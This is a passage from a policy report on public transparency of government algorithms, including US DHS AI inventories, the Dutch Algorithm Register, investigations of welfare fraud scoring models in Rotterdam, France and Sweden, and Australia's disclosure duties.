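The Oregon case also provides a check on the inventory's entry for ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir. The department classed ELITE as not high-impact because its outputs are "limited to normalized address data". In court, ICE agents described using an app called Elite in their operations. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* calls it a map-based surveillance app and reports that the testimony and the judge's findings indicate that it was one of two tools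 that helped drive street arrests. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the AI component may only extract and tidy addresses while the app around it helps agents decide where to go. But a reader of the inventory would not guess that ELITE had anything to do with which neighbourhoods ICE visited.

Court records can also show where data goes afterwards. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that records from a Maine lawsuit, brought by people who observe ICE's operations, show that information ICE holds on a person can feed into CBP's border screening. All this evidence emerged only after somebody had been stopped, watched or arrested and had then found a lawyer.

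### Backlogs and exemptions

Federal agencies normally have 20 working days to answer an information request. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, they received about 1.5 million requests, a record, and processed nearly as many. They finished the year with about 267,000 overdue, a third more than a year earlier. At that year's pace, clearing the backlog would take about nine weeks if no new requests arrived.

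A government-wide average makes the system look quicker than it is for a journalist or campaigner. Homeland Security receives more than half of all federal requests, mostly from people who want their own immigration files, and staff can handle those in bulk. A request for every policy on a face recognition app takes longer because staff have to search several offices and review each page.

Two exemptions matter most for these tools. Exemption 7(E) lets agencies withhold law enforcement techniques and procedures if disclosure could reasonably be expected to risk helping people get around the law. Courts are less willing to apply it to techniques the public already knows about. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone else. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) made Exemption 4 easier to invoke. The Supreme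 Court ruled that information qualifies as confidential if the supplier keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, even if the supplier does not show that disclosure would substantially harm its competitive position.

NEC's technical manuals would probably qualify under Exemption 4, but ICE's privacy form would not, because ICE and CBP wrote it. Exemption 7(E) might cover the similarity score at which the app declares a match. Since 2016 American agencies have had to foresee some harm from disclosure before using either exemption, but unlike British officials, they do not have to weigh that harm against the public interest in knowing how often an app misidentifies people.

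The department has said little publicly to justify its secrecy. On 29 October 2025 it told 404 Media that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. It could have made reasonable arguments. A fugitive who knows that agents carry the app can cover his face or avoid the places where they work. Someone who knows which databases the app searches can work out whether they include a photograph of him. Details of how a phone connects to those databases could help a hacker.

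These arguments support withholding match thresholds, network details and plans for particular operations. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the storage period or the fact that people have no right to refuse, because a fugitive cannot exploit either. Disclosures, including the department's own, also undermined its position. CBP, one of its agencies, confirmed that its agents were using the app. 404 Media published details of the privacy form two days after the department's refusal, and three months later the department listed the app's name and supplier in a public spreadsheet.

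### Disclosure before use in New York

Some American cities require police to disclose a surveillance tool before they use it. New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the NYPD to publish a draft policy for each new tool at least 90 days before using it. The policy must cover what the tool does, the rules for using it, how long the police keep the data and who else can see it. The public has 45 days to comment. The NYPD does not need anyone's approval, unlike police in Seattle and Oakland, where elected councillors vote on such tools.

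The NYPD opposed the law, arguing that the policies would help criminals and terrorists avoid detection. Homeland Security could claim the same exploitation risk. Whether the policies create this risk depends on how much detail they contain, and in practice they have contained little.

A similar federal law would have required Homeland Security to publish a policy for Mobile Fortify by 19 February 2025, 90 days before the app's official start date. The department's officials completed the privacy form that month, so they had already written down much of what the policy would need.

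New York's law also requires an independent audit. In the first audit, in 2022, the city's inspector general for the police found that the NYPD had largely met the law's literal requirements by publishing 36 policies. But the NYPD had grouped several technologies under one policy and reused general wording across many of the policies. The inspector general concluded that the policies were not detailed enough to properly audit how the police used each tool. Grouping technologies is worse for outsiders than repeating wording, because a new tool can fall under an old policy without the police announcing it.

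The city council amended the law in 2025 to require a separate policy for each distinct tool and to make the police give the inspector general an itemised list. The inspector general can now compare the list with the published policies, which should reveal whether several tools have been grouped under one policy. The list would still omit a detective's free trial of a tool such as Clearview unless the police department had found out about it.

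People who want to know how officers use face recognition still depend on requests and lawsuits. In 2019 Clare Garvie of Georgetown University used records from a suit against the NYPD to show that detectives had searched for a suspected beer thief with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson. Their picture of the suspect was blurred, and they thought he looked like Harrelson. In 2022, more than a year after the NYPD's face recognition policy became public, a judge ordered the department to release about 2,700 documents on its surveillance of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, including its use of face recognition.

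## The Netherlands: a register checked against an audit

In 2024 the Dutch national audit office asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had tried. They named 433, of which 22 (5%) were on the national Algorithm Register. Few other governments have an official figure of this kind, but how well it measures the register's coverage depends on which of the 433 systems belonged there.

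### How the register began

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and made many of them repay money they were entitled to. The authority used an algorithm to help choose whom to check, and for years the algorithm treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The register followed in December 2022, and DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) describes it as a response to the scandal.

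An entry lists an algorithm's purpose, the data it uses, its legal basis, how people check its output and whether the organisation has assessed its impact. The organisation also puts the algorithm in one of three classes: AI that is high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, "impactful" algorithms with direct legal consequences for citizens, and all other algorithms. Organisations can register any algorithm, including one that only follows rules a person wrote.

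No Dutch law requires organisations to use the register. In January 2025 members of parliament asked the government to consider a legal duty. Eddie van Marum, a state secretary at the interior ministry, decided against one for the time being (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). He pointed out that ministries had already promised to register their high-risk AI by the end of 2025. He also planned to turn the government's guidance on algorithms into a standard that auditors could test organisations against.

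Van Marum wrote that complete and correct registration depends on solid supervision. That is probably right, but a supervisor can do little about a missing entry if the organisation isn't required to make one. The ministries' promise also doesn't bind municipalities, which run many of the algorithms that affect people's benefits.

### What the auditors counted

The figure of 5% comes from the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024). The auditors chose 70 organisations that affect citizens and businesses, including ministries, the police, the tax authority and benefit agencies. They asked each to complete a questionnaire for every AI system it was using, was testing or had tested in the previous five years, and all of them replied.

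The auditors used the AI Act's definition of AI, which they took to mean algorithms that learn from data. They therefore did not count programs that apply benefit rules to decide whether someone qualifies, though such programs could be on the register. They also left out military and national security systems, and officials' use of tools such as ChatGPT on personal accounts.

Of the 433 systems, 120 were in use, 167 were experiments still under way, 141 had ended and 5 had no known status. The auditors note that not every system has to be on the register, and an experiment that ended in 2021 arguably doesn't belong there. They did not publish how many of the 22 registered systems were in use, so for any narrower group readers can calculate only the maximum share that the register could have covered.

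| Systems reported to the auditors | Number | Share on the register |
|---|---|---|
| All | 433 | 5% |
| In use or in a current experiment | 287 | At most 8% |
| With a direct effect on citizens or businesses | 140 | At most 16% |
| In use | 120 | At most 18% |

Even if all 22 registered systems were in use, at least 98 working systems were missing. But the 5% figure is easy to misread. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit's English summary, does not mention that some systems do not have to be registered. Some senators later quoted 5% as the share of high-risk systems on the register, a share the auditors had not calculated.

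A few of the missing systems were listed publicly elsewhere. The employee insurance agency UWV, for example, uses a model to predict who will have no income when their unemployment benefit ends. The auditors cite the model's entry in a separate register on UWV's website.

Coverage was probably lower than the table suggests, because the auditors followed up blank answers but did not check whether the organisations had listed all their AI systems. One organisation told them that suppliers increasingly build AI into ordinary software, so it could easily buy AI without knowing. If the 70 organisations had overlooked 30 systems in use, none of them on the register, the maximum coverage of systems in use would fall from 18% to 15%.

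The count also helps explain why entries were missing. At the American tax agency, some officials did not know that a contractor used AI, so they could not have listed it. But the Dutch organisations knew about at least 98 working systems they had not registered, since they described them to the auditors. They had less reason to describe them to the public, because registration was voluntary, the deadlines were more than a year away and each entry took staff time.

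Outside researchers had found far fewer systems. *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), a survey of the law on automated decisions, cites three scans by the research institute TNO, which identified 74 AI applications in Dutch government in 2019, 165 in 2021 and 266 in 2024. Municipalities accounted for 39% of the 2024 total, which leaves about 160 for all other public bodies. The auditors' 433 came from only 70 organisations. The two counts differ somewhat in scope, and the auditors included experiments that had ended, but their official questionnaire evidently found many systems that researchers had missed.

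### A longer list

The register had 675 entries at the start of 2025. According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), it had 1,034 in July 2025, 1,421 in April 2026 and 1,450 in early June. The number of entries grew by 37% between July 2025 and April 2026.

The register's coverage also depends on how many algorithms the government uses, which nobody has counted. For example, if Dutch public bodies had 10,000 algorithms in July 2025 and 14,000 the following April, the register would have covered about 10% of them on both dates. The 1,450 entries also cannot be compared with the auditors' 433 systems, because the register includes algorithms used by municipalities and algorithms that are not AI.

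Some of the new entries also matter very little. The thousandth was a pilot from the Copyright Monitoring Board, which had not yet made AI part of its supervision, according to Digital Government's *1000th algorithm published in Algorithm Register* (2025). Municipalities often buy similar software, such as tools that remove names from documents, and each municipality can add its own entry.

The dashboard does show where the register has few or no entries. About 140 of the 342 municipalities had none in June 2026. Some of these are small, but they included Zwolle, Maastricht and Dordrecht, and it is hard to believe that cities of that size use no algorithms. Amsterdam had 69 entries, Utrecht had 45, and Rotterdam, which once used a model to score welfare recipients for fraud, had 28. Only 2 of the 25 regional public health services had any. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens,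 says smaller organisations are making slower progress because they lack staff, and it has asked the government to invest in the register.

### The deadline for high-risk systems

All ministries had finished registering their high-risk AI by the end of 2025, according to the interior ministry's annual report on central government operations, *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025*. There were surprisingly few systems, either 8 or 12 in total. The report gives 4 for 2024 and 8 for 2025 but doesn't make clear whether the second figure includes the first.

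The 70 organisations had told the auditors about 30 high-risk systems in use or on trial. Part of the gap may exist because the auditors surveyed the police and benefit agencies, which the ministries' figures may leave out. Some experiments may also have ended. But the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2025) reported in July that the justice and asylum ministries and their agencies had published 3 high-risk systems and still had 7 to publish. Those 10 systems would exceed the total for all ministries if that total was 8.

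Organisations may also have changed their minds about which systems are high-risk. The auditors warned that organisations had an incentive to choose a lower class, since high-risk systems must meet much stricter rules. Three organisations had systems for comparing fingerprints, which one classed as minimal risk, another as limited risk and the third as high risk. The AI Act classifies systems by what an organisation uses them for, so all three could have been right. Still, a ministry that moves a system to a lower class can keep its promise on high-risk AI without registering that system.

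Registration of impactful algorithms has been slower. In 2024 the auditors understood that government policy required organisations to register these by the end of 2025 too. The infrastructure ministry later asked each of its units to register at least one by then and the rest by 2026, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2025). The climate ministry had no entries of any kind in June 2025, according to the Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei's *Brief van de minister van Klimaat en Groene Groei* (2025).

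There does not appear to be a newer count to compare with the one from 2024. Van Marum asked the government's internal auditors to test the quality and completeness of the register, but they do not seem to have published a result. Their work may not measure coverage anyway. The interior ministry's examples of what they would examine are readability, correct risk classes, the number of completed fields and consistency between an organisation's entries. An auditor could check all of these without looking for algorithms missing from the register. The national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer) has continued to examine individual tools, and its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026) called for improvements to a customs algorithm.

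### Do registers improve oversight?

Cath and Jansen criticized the Amsterdam and Helsinki lists in reply to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had welcomed the lists. They objected that the entries were mostly uncontroversial, and argued that such a list gives a false sense of oversight because residents may conclude that the city has its AI under control.

The complaint about uncontentious entries applies less to the national register, where 41 high-risk systems and 653 impactful algorithms made up 48% of the total in June 2026. The point about false reassurance is harder to dismiss. The statement that every ministry has registered its high-risk AI sounds like full coverage, but the ministries themselves decided what counted, as with the British target.

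A register also can't replace someone with the power to investigate. In July 2024 the data protection authority criticised the student finance agency for a fraud-detection algorithm that was "discriminatory in nature", and UWV for illegally using algorithms to look for unemployment benefit fraud, DutchNews reported. Students could have learned from a register entry that the first algorithm existed, but showing that it discriminated required knowing which students the agency had checked.

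Nieuwenhuizen's study of Dutch algorithm registers offers some support to both sides. She found few assessments of effects on human rights, and many municipalities with no entries. But she found that registering an algorithm made officials examine it.

The auditors' results fit the first of these findings. Organisations had a documented risk assessment for only 132 of the 287 systems in use or on trial (46%), and had none for a third of the high-risk systems. Most of the assessments were about privacy. A privacy assessment might establish that an agency may lawfully use someone's address, but miss that using the address leads the model to single out one ethnic group.

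Nieuwenhuizen's finding about officials is the best argument for keeping registers that few people read. An official who has to write down a model's legal basis may discover that nobody has checked it. One organisation complained to the auditors that developers were losing too much time to such tasks. This is a real drawback, but the work seems worthwhile for a model that affects people's income. However, only organisations that register benefit, and those that have never examined their algorithms are probably the least likely to volunteer. This is a better reason for a legal duty to register than the hope that citizens will browse the entries.

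### The probation service's risk tools

In February 2026 justice ministry inspectors reported serious errors in the algorithms that the probation service, Reclassering Nederland, used to estimate whether people would reoffend. The service used them in about 44,000 cases a year, and judges used the resulting reports when deciding on sentences and early release. DutchNews' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the system was wrong 20% of the time, but does not specify whether the errors were miscalculated scores or failed predictions.

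The worst problems were in a tool called OxRec. Since 2018, the service had swapped the formulas for convicted people and suspects. The tool did not take proper account of drug use and left out serious psychological problems. Both tend to raise the risk of reoffending, so people with these problems received scores that were too low. OxRec was also based on old data about prisoners in Sweden. The service stopped using the tools, and its director said she could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, though she thought it very unlikely.

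It is unclear whether the probation service had registered the tools. DutchNews does not mention the register, and the service was not among the 70 organisations that the auditors had surveyed. Researchers knew about OxRec by 2020, when they warned the justice ministry that the tool's use of postcodes could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling. But the swapped formulas stayed hidden from the public for about eight years from 2018.

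A register entry would probably not have exposed the swapped formulas, because the officials writing it would have described how they thought OxRec worked, unaware of the error. Finding it required calculating scores independently for real cases and comparing them with the service's own, and the inspectors could demand the access needed to do this. They examined the tools as part of a wider study of government algorithms that followed the scandals over childcare benefits and student finance, not because of a register entry.

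### Slow answers to requests

Outsiders can ask for documents about an algorithm under the Open Government Act, which took effect in May 2022. Central government organisations have four weeks to decide and can take two more. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations reports that ministries still missed the deadline for most requests in 2025.

The delays are getting shorter, though. The share of requests that ministries completed on time rose by 10 percentage points in 2025, despite their receiving 7% more requests than in 2024. They also incurred less in penalties for late decisions, but on more requests. Since January 2025 the government has published quarterly figures for each ministry, so requesters can see which are slowest.

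Each organisation completed a questionnaire about its AI systems for the auditors and may still have a copy. This makes it easier to request information, because someone could ask for the completed questionnaire without naming any system, much as the British requester asked for DWP's list of planned entries.

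## Welfare fraud scoring in Rotterdam, France and Sweden

Rotterdam lists algorithms on the Dutch register, but the public learned how its welfare fraud model worked from journalists. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, spent two years investigating the model and published its findings with the magazine WIRED in March 2023. It later examined similar systems in France and Sweden.

The reporters wanted each agency's finished model, the code used to build it, and the data it had learned from. With all three, they could score people themselves instead of relying on the agency's description. Lighthouse Reports (2023) counts more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, most of which led to long correspondence or appeals. Out of dozens of cities, only Rotterdam handed over a finished model. At least one other request produced code, from France's family benefits agency, which had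 blacked out the variable names.

### How the reporters got Rotterdam's model

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021 the city gave each of them a risk score between 0 and 1, using a model it built with help from the consultancy Accenture. It investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Some only had to send in documents such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, reportedly counting toothbrushes to see how many people lived there. Hundreds of people lost their benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*.

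Rotterdam answered the first request with the code, a list of variables ranked by importance, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, reports that the city released the model itself only in autumn 2022, after months of sometimes contentious negotiation. The city's director of income said it had done so to be open and to learn from outsiders. The release also carried less risk by then, because the city had stopped using the model in 2021.

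Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead, it sent a web page with charts of each variable, and the page's source code contained the real records behind the charts. The city said this should not have happened and asked the reporters to delete the data. The reporters took legal advice, restricted access to the records and kept them until publication.

The records had no names, phone numbers or postcodes. But the model used 315 facts about each person, including their relationships and caseworkers' comments on their appearance, so someone who knew a claimant well might have recognised them. The city's refusal was therefore reasonable. The reporters could run their best tests only because of a data breach. With the charts alone, they could have invented plausible claimants but would not have known which characteristics tend to go together.

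### Who scored higher

The model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree checks a person against up to nine criteria, such as whether they are a woman, and gives a value that depends on the results. Each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and the model combines all the values into the risk score.

Braun and colleagues counted a score as high-risk if it was in the top tenth of the training data. Their simpler test, statistical parity, asks whether two groups are equally likely to get a high-risk score:

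P(high risk | group A) = P(high risk | group B)

A difference on this test may come from something other than group membership itself. Parents, for example, might score higher because more of them have money problems. The second test therefore holds everything else constant. To test gender, the reporters made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both.

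The results for parents show why both tests are useful. In the real data, parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the whole dataset. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the proportion scored as high-risk was only 1.09 times the expected 10%. Most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents tend to share.

| Group | Compared with | How many times as likely to be high-risk |
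|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch | Good Dutch | 2.22 |
| Has not passed the Dutch language requirement | Passed it about two years ago | More than 1.5 |
| Women | Men | 1.25 |
| Mothers with money problems | Men with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 |
| Migrant mothers | Single Dutch men | More than 5 |

All these figures come from the second kind of test, so they measure how a characteristic affects the model's score. They may not match how often the model flags real people with that characteristic. When the reporters ran the simpler test on artificial data, men were slightly more likely than women to be rated high-risk, because other characteristics outweighed the penalty for being a woman.

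The tests cannot show whether the higher scores were deserved, because the reporters did not know which people in the data had broken the rules and so could not compare error rates between groups. If people with poor Dutch make more mistakes on their forms, an accurate model would flag them more often. The reporters also note that recorded fraud depends on whom a city has investigated in the past.

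There is stronger evidence that the model was poor. Age affected the score more than any other variable, and young people scored highest. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample as large as the full training set would have included about 880. Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks found any violation in about 21% of cases, so checks on people the model selected would have found one in about 32% of cases, and about two-thirds of those people would have done nothing wrong.

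A register entry could have listed Dutch language skills among the inputs, but it would not normally include the fact that poor Dutch more than doubled a person's chance of being flagged, or that the scoring of young people was based on 52 cases. The city's code also included a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often. An official might truthfully have recorded this in the register as a bias test, although Rotterdam confirmed that the script had never been used.

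### What French law promises

French law gives outsiders unusually strong rights to information about algorithms. Under the Digital Republic Act of October 2016, anyone can request the source code of a public body's software, unless releasing it would harm a protected interest such as public security. If an algorithm contributes to a decision about a person, the public body must tell them so and, on request, explain the rules the algorithm applied. The Senate added the duty to tell people, despite the government's opposition, because people cannot ask about an algorithm they do not know about.

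The Act also requires public bodies with at least 50 staff to publish the rules of the main algorithms on which they base decisions about individuals. The requirement resembles a compulsory register, except that each body publishes its own information.

These rights have worked badly in practice. In 2023, Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues tried to get information about 14 algorithms used by public bodies and companies, from a metro turnstile to a tax fraud model (*L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*, 2025). They received six substantive replies, five of which were refusals. The sixth came from the public employment service, which sent the code it used to prioritise jobseekers' emails.

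A requester who is refused must go to the Commission for Access to Administrative Documents (CADA) before suing. Ducros and colleagues wanted to study how CADA handled requests for code, but it could not supply a full set of its own opinions because it had no efficient way to remove people's names. One of the researchers complained to CADA, which gave itself a year to release the older opinions but missed the deadline. Few cases reach court. The researchers found only two relevant judgments on access to source code between June 2022 and August 2024.

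### Getting the French code one version at a time

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf) runs France's family benefits system, which covers about 32 million people. Since 2010 it has scored households to decide whose files to check. The scoring system predicts overpayments of more than €600 over six months, whether or not the claimant was dishonest, though reporters often call it a fraud model.

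The existence of the system was no secret. When the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2022) asked for documents, it mentioned that it had already read a notice and an opinion from the data protection regulator on Cnaf's own website. The group wanted the variables and their weights, and it took several requests by different people to get them:

| Date | Who asked | What Cnaf released |
|---|---|---|
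| 2021 | Lighthouse Reports and a journalist from AlgorithmWatch | Code without the variable names |
| March 2023 | La Quadrature du Net | Code for the 2010 and 2014 versions, with some variables withheld |
| After June 2023 | Le Monde | Full code for both old versions, and the current one with most variable names removed |
| January 2026 | Nobody: Cnaf published it | Full code for a new model |

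The first requesters appealed and lost, according to Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition*. La Quadrature du Net obtained more because CADA ruled in December 2022 that Cnaf had to release versions of the model it no longer used. La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) recounts that Cnaf still withheld some variables from the 2014 version because they might be in the current model. But Le Monde, which made its request three months later, received the 2014 version with every variable name visible. Cnaf also left ten variable names visible in the current model, perhaps by mistake.

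Lighthouse Reports and Le Monde then needed only about six months for their investigation. They focused on the 2014 version, a logistic regression with 33 variables, which is much easier to examine than Rotterdam's 500 trees. Each fact about a household adds or subtracts up to 0.89 points, and a formula converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of about 0.41 gives 0.6. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine* uses 0.6 as an approximate threshold, because 89% of the people flagged scored at least that high. A typical family with a stable income scored 0.33, and a typical person who worked while receiving disability benefit scored 0.66.

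Some rules were arbitrary. A household's score fell if it had emailed Cnaf within the past two months, rose if its last email was three or four months old, and fell again at five months. Someone with a score of 0.52 could cross the threshold by not emailing for a few months. A register entry that listed "contact with the agency" as an input would not have shown this pattern.

The French model was probably better than Rotterdam's at finding what it was built to find. Cnaf trained it on households selected at random, about 10,500 a year, so past suspicion did not distort the data. Of the households flagged since 2019, 35% had to repay money, compared with about 15% in random checks in 2016 and 2017. A further 17% of the investigations found that Cnaf owed the household money. Without results for each group, Lighthouse Reports could not tell whether the model was wrong more often about single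 parents or disabled people.

The model's share of checks depends on which checks are counted. Cnaf's press pack, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), puts it at less than 1% of the agency's 31.5 million checks in 2024. But most of those are automatic comparisons of data. The model accounted for 6.5% of the 2.5 million checks that staff carried out, or about 160,000. Lighthouse Reports gives an earlier figure of seven in ten for the most intrusive investigations, which can include home visits.

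### The case before the Council of State

In July 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked Cnaf to stop scoring people. Cnaf did not reply, which counts as a refusal under French law, so in October the organisations took the case to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. Ten more organisations have since joined the case. According to Amnesty International's *France* (2024), the system treats disabled people, single parents and people in poverty with suspicion.

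Cnaf and the claimants disagree about whether the score counts as a decision. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Cnaf says an employee decides whether to open a check. The claimants point to the minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee, quoted in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), which record that staff check almost all files in the top 1% of scores. If so, the employee's decision is mostly a formality for those households. Whether the score counts as a decision may also affect the duty to publish, which covers only algorithms on which a body bases decisions about individuals.

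The claimants' best evidence of discrimination is a study by Cnaf's statisticians of everyone who received benefits in 2024. It found that recipients of several benefits, including income support and an allowance for disabled children, were over-represented in the top 5% of scores. Cnaf told the court that the study was not reliable or meaningful. It also said that the model tends by design to select poorer households more often than richer ones, and that random selection would only shift the burden of checks to other people. That is true, but it does not settle whether the current burden is fair.

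The French ombudsperson, the Défenseur des droits, sent the Council of State an opinion in October 2025 that confirmed the discrimination, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

### Sweden's data came from the supervisor

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, uses machine learning to choose which claims to investigate, including claims for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked how the system worked, but the agency refused to say, arguing that the details would help people avoid detection.

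After the refusal, the reporters obtained data from the Inspectorate for Social Insurance, which supervises the agency. The Inspectorate had studied the system in 2018 and still had data on people selected for investigation in 2017. The data covered people the model had flagged and people the agency had chosen at random, and included the result of each investigation.

The Swedish team never saw the model, but it had the investigation results that the reporters in Rotterdam lacked. It could therefore test how often the model flagged each group and how often it flagged people who had done nothing wrong. The findings, published in November 2024, showed that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree. It was also worse at finding men and richer people who had broken the rules. These findings are more informative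 than a difference in scores because they show which groups were most affected by the model's mistakes. They do not prove that the model was unfair, though. If one group breaks the rules more often than another, even a model whose scores are equally reliable for both will usually flag more of the innocent people in that group.

The agency replied that its system was lawful and that people entitled to the benefit would receive it even if the model flagged them. That does not answer the complaint, because an innocent parent who is flagged still has to go through an investigation and may wait longer for the money. The data were seven years old when the findings appeared, so the agency may have changed the model since. It could have shown this by releasing newer results for each group, without revealing how to avoid being flagged.

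### Did disclosure help anyone cheat?

According to the union CGT Finances, Cnaf argued that the criteria should stay secret because fraudsters who knew them could make false claims that avoided them. A British tribunal accepted much the same argument from DWP as common sense. France has some experience that can be used to test this argument.

Cnaf mainly withheld the names of the variables and their weights. Most of the variables it has since published would be hard for a claimant to manipulate. They include the amount of benefit the household has received, whether a guardian manages the file and whether a child is over 19. But anyone who knew the old rule about emails could have lowered their score by writing to Cnaf every month. The new model does not use contact with the agency, so Cnaf has less reason to keep the model secret.

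One remaining variable counts how often claimants lower the income figure that Cnaf now fills in for them. To avoid attention, dishonest claimants might make fewer false corrections, but honest claimants might also leave a figure that is too high and receive less than they are due.

Cnaf does not appear to have cited any case of someone using the released code to cheat. The old versions became public in 2023, and Cnaf says they may have shared variables with the model it used until the end of 2025. Cnaf published its new model in full in January 2026 and was still using it in April, according to another of its press packs (Cnaf (2026)).

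This is only weak evidence that disclosure is safe, because successful cheats would not show up in Cnaf's results. But if claimants were using the code to avoid detection, Cnaf's random checks should find more overpayments among people with low scores than they did before publication. Cnaf has the data to make this comparison, and good reason to make it, because about 26% of the fraud it detects comes from checks that its model selects, according to its technical note (Cnaf (2026)).

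Secrecy about the 2018 model is now particularly hard to justify. Any variables it shares with the new model are already public, and a fraudster can gain nothing from the rest because Cnaf no longer uses them. Those variables could still matter in court, because Cnaf was using the 2018 model when it refused to stop scoring people. La Quadrature du Net asked for the model again on 28 January 2026 and had received no answer when it filed its latest arguments in February.

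Rotterdam's case provides little evidence about this risk, because the city had stopped using its model before releasing it. The city declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

### What changed afterwards

Rotterdam paused its model in 2021, two years before the investigation that is sometimes credited with ending it. A WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund attributes the pause to findings by government-backed auditors that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results. The city told Braun and colleagues that its own tests had also found bias, and that it had changed the variables four times without removing the bias. It accepted the reporters' overall findings, which showed the public the extent of a problem that officials already knew about.

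More changed in France. In 2023 Cnaf's director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed to Le Monde that the agency had never audited any of its models for bias. By the end of 2025 it had an ethics committee that included claimants' representatives, and its statisticians had compared how the old and new models scored different groups. The new model leaves out nationality, gender, address, contact with the agency and past investigations. Cnaf says it needed a new model anyway because of the change to pre-filled income forms, so the campaign probably had less effect on the timing than on the design and the decision to publish.

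The ombudsperson, the Défenseur des droits, is still not satisfied and, in a heading of *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), calls Cnaf's evaluation of the effects on the people it targets "défaillante" (deficient). Anyone can now use the published code to calculate an imaginary household's score, but not to find out which real households score highest, because that depends on how the variables combine across millions of files. The claimants could show the court who was in the top 5% only because some of them sit on the ethics committee, to which Cnaf had given its study.

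## Australia: a duty to publish inside the freedom of information law

Like France, Australia combines a right to request documents with a duty to publish some information without a request. Under the Information Publication Scheme, part of the Freedom of Information Act 1982, federal agencies must publish their decision-making powers and "operational information" on their websites. Operational information is whatever helps an agency make decisions or recommendations that affect members of the public, such as its rules, guidelines and practices. Agencies must keep it accurate, up to date and complete, but can leave out anything the Act would let them withhold from a requester.

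Under the Act, an agency that fails to publish operational information must also not put anyone at a disadvantage that they could lawfully have avoided by reading it. In its guidelines for agencies, *Part 13 Information Publication Scheme* (2026), the regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), gives the example of a benefit whose closing date appears only in an unpublished document. This protection would help only some of the people an algorithm affects. It could help claimants who would have acted on a rule like Cnaf's about emails, but not people selected for a fraud check because of their age, which they cannot change.

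Automation is a sensitive subject in Australia because of Robodebt, a scheme that averaged welfare recipients' incomes to work out how much to recover from them. A royal commission found that this use of averaging did not comply with social security law. It recommended that departments disclose on their websites when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language, and let independent experts examine the algorithms.

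### Which agencies disclose automated decisions

In January 2026, OAIC published *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a review of how well agencies disclose automation. The review covered any technology that automates a decision, from a benefit calculator to machine learning. Australian agencies can generally let a computer make a decision only if legislation allows it, so OAIC looked for laws that do. It found 64, which gave 23 agencies this power.

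In October 2025 the reviewers searched each agency's website much as a member of the public might, without asking the agency about its use of automation. They read its publication plan and its statement on AI, if it had one, and searched Google for phrases such as "automated decision". If an agency did not disclose any automation, they looked for outside evidence, such as news articles and independent reports.

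| What the agency published | Agencies | With outside evidence of automation |
|---|---|---|
| That it automates decisions | 4 | 3 |
| A reference to automation, without confirming its use | 9 | 2 |
| Nothing about automation | 10 | 1 |

The four agencies were the tax office, Services Australia (which pays benefits), the Department of Veterans' Affairs and the health department. Services Australia described three broad types of automation, and Veterans' Affairs listed the services where it may automate decisions, but OAIC thought none of the four clearly explained how it used automation. None of the 23 agencies had published a policy on automation. The table shows three agencies that probably automate decisions without disclosing it, as do OAIC's agency-by-agency results, but OAIC's summary gives two.

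One of the three was a regulator whose AI statement said it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight. The reviewers learned from an explanatory document for legislation that the regulator's online portal calculates fees automatically. Both statements could be true, since a fee calculator need not involve AI. But someone who read only the AI statement would not learn about the calculator, and even simple automation can matter, as it did in Robodebt, where the averaging was basic arithmetic.

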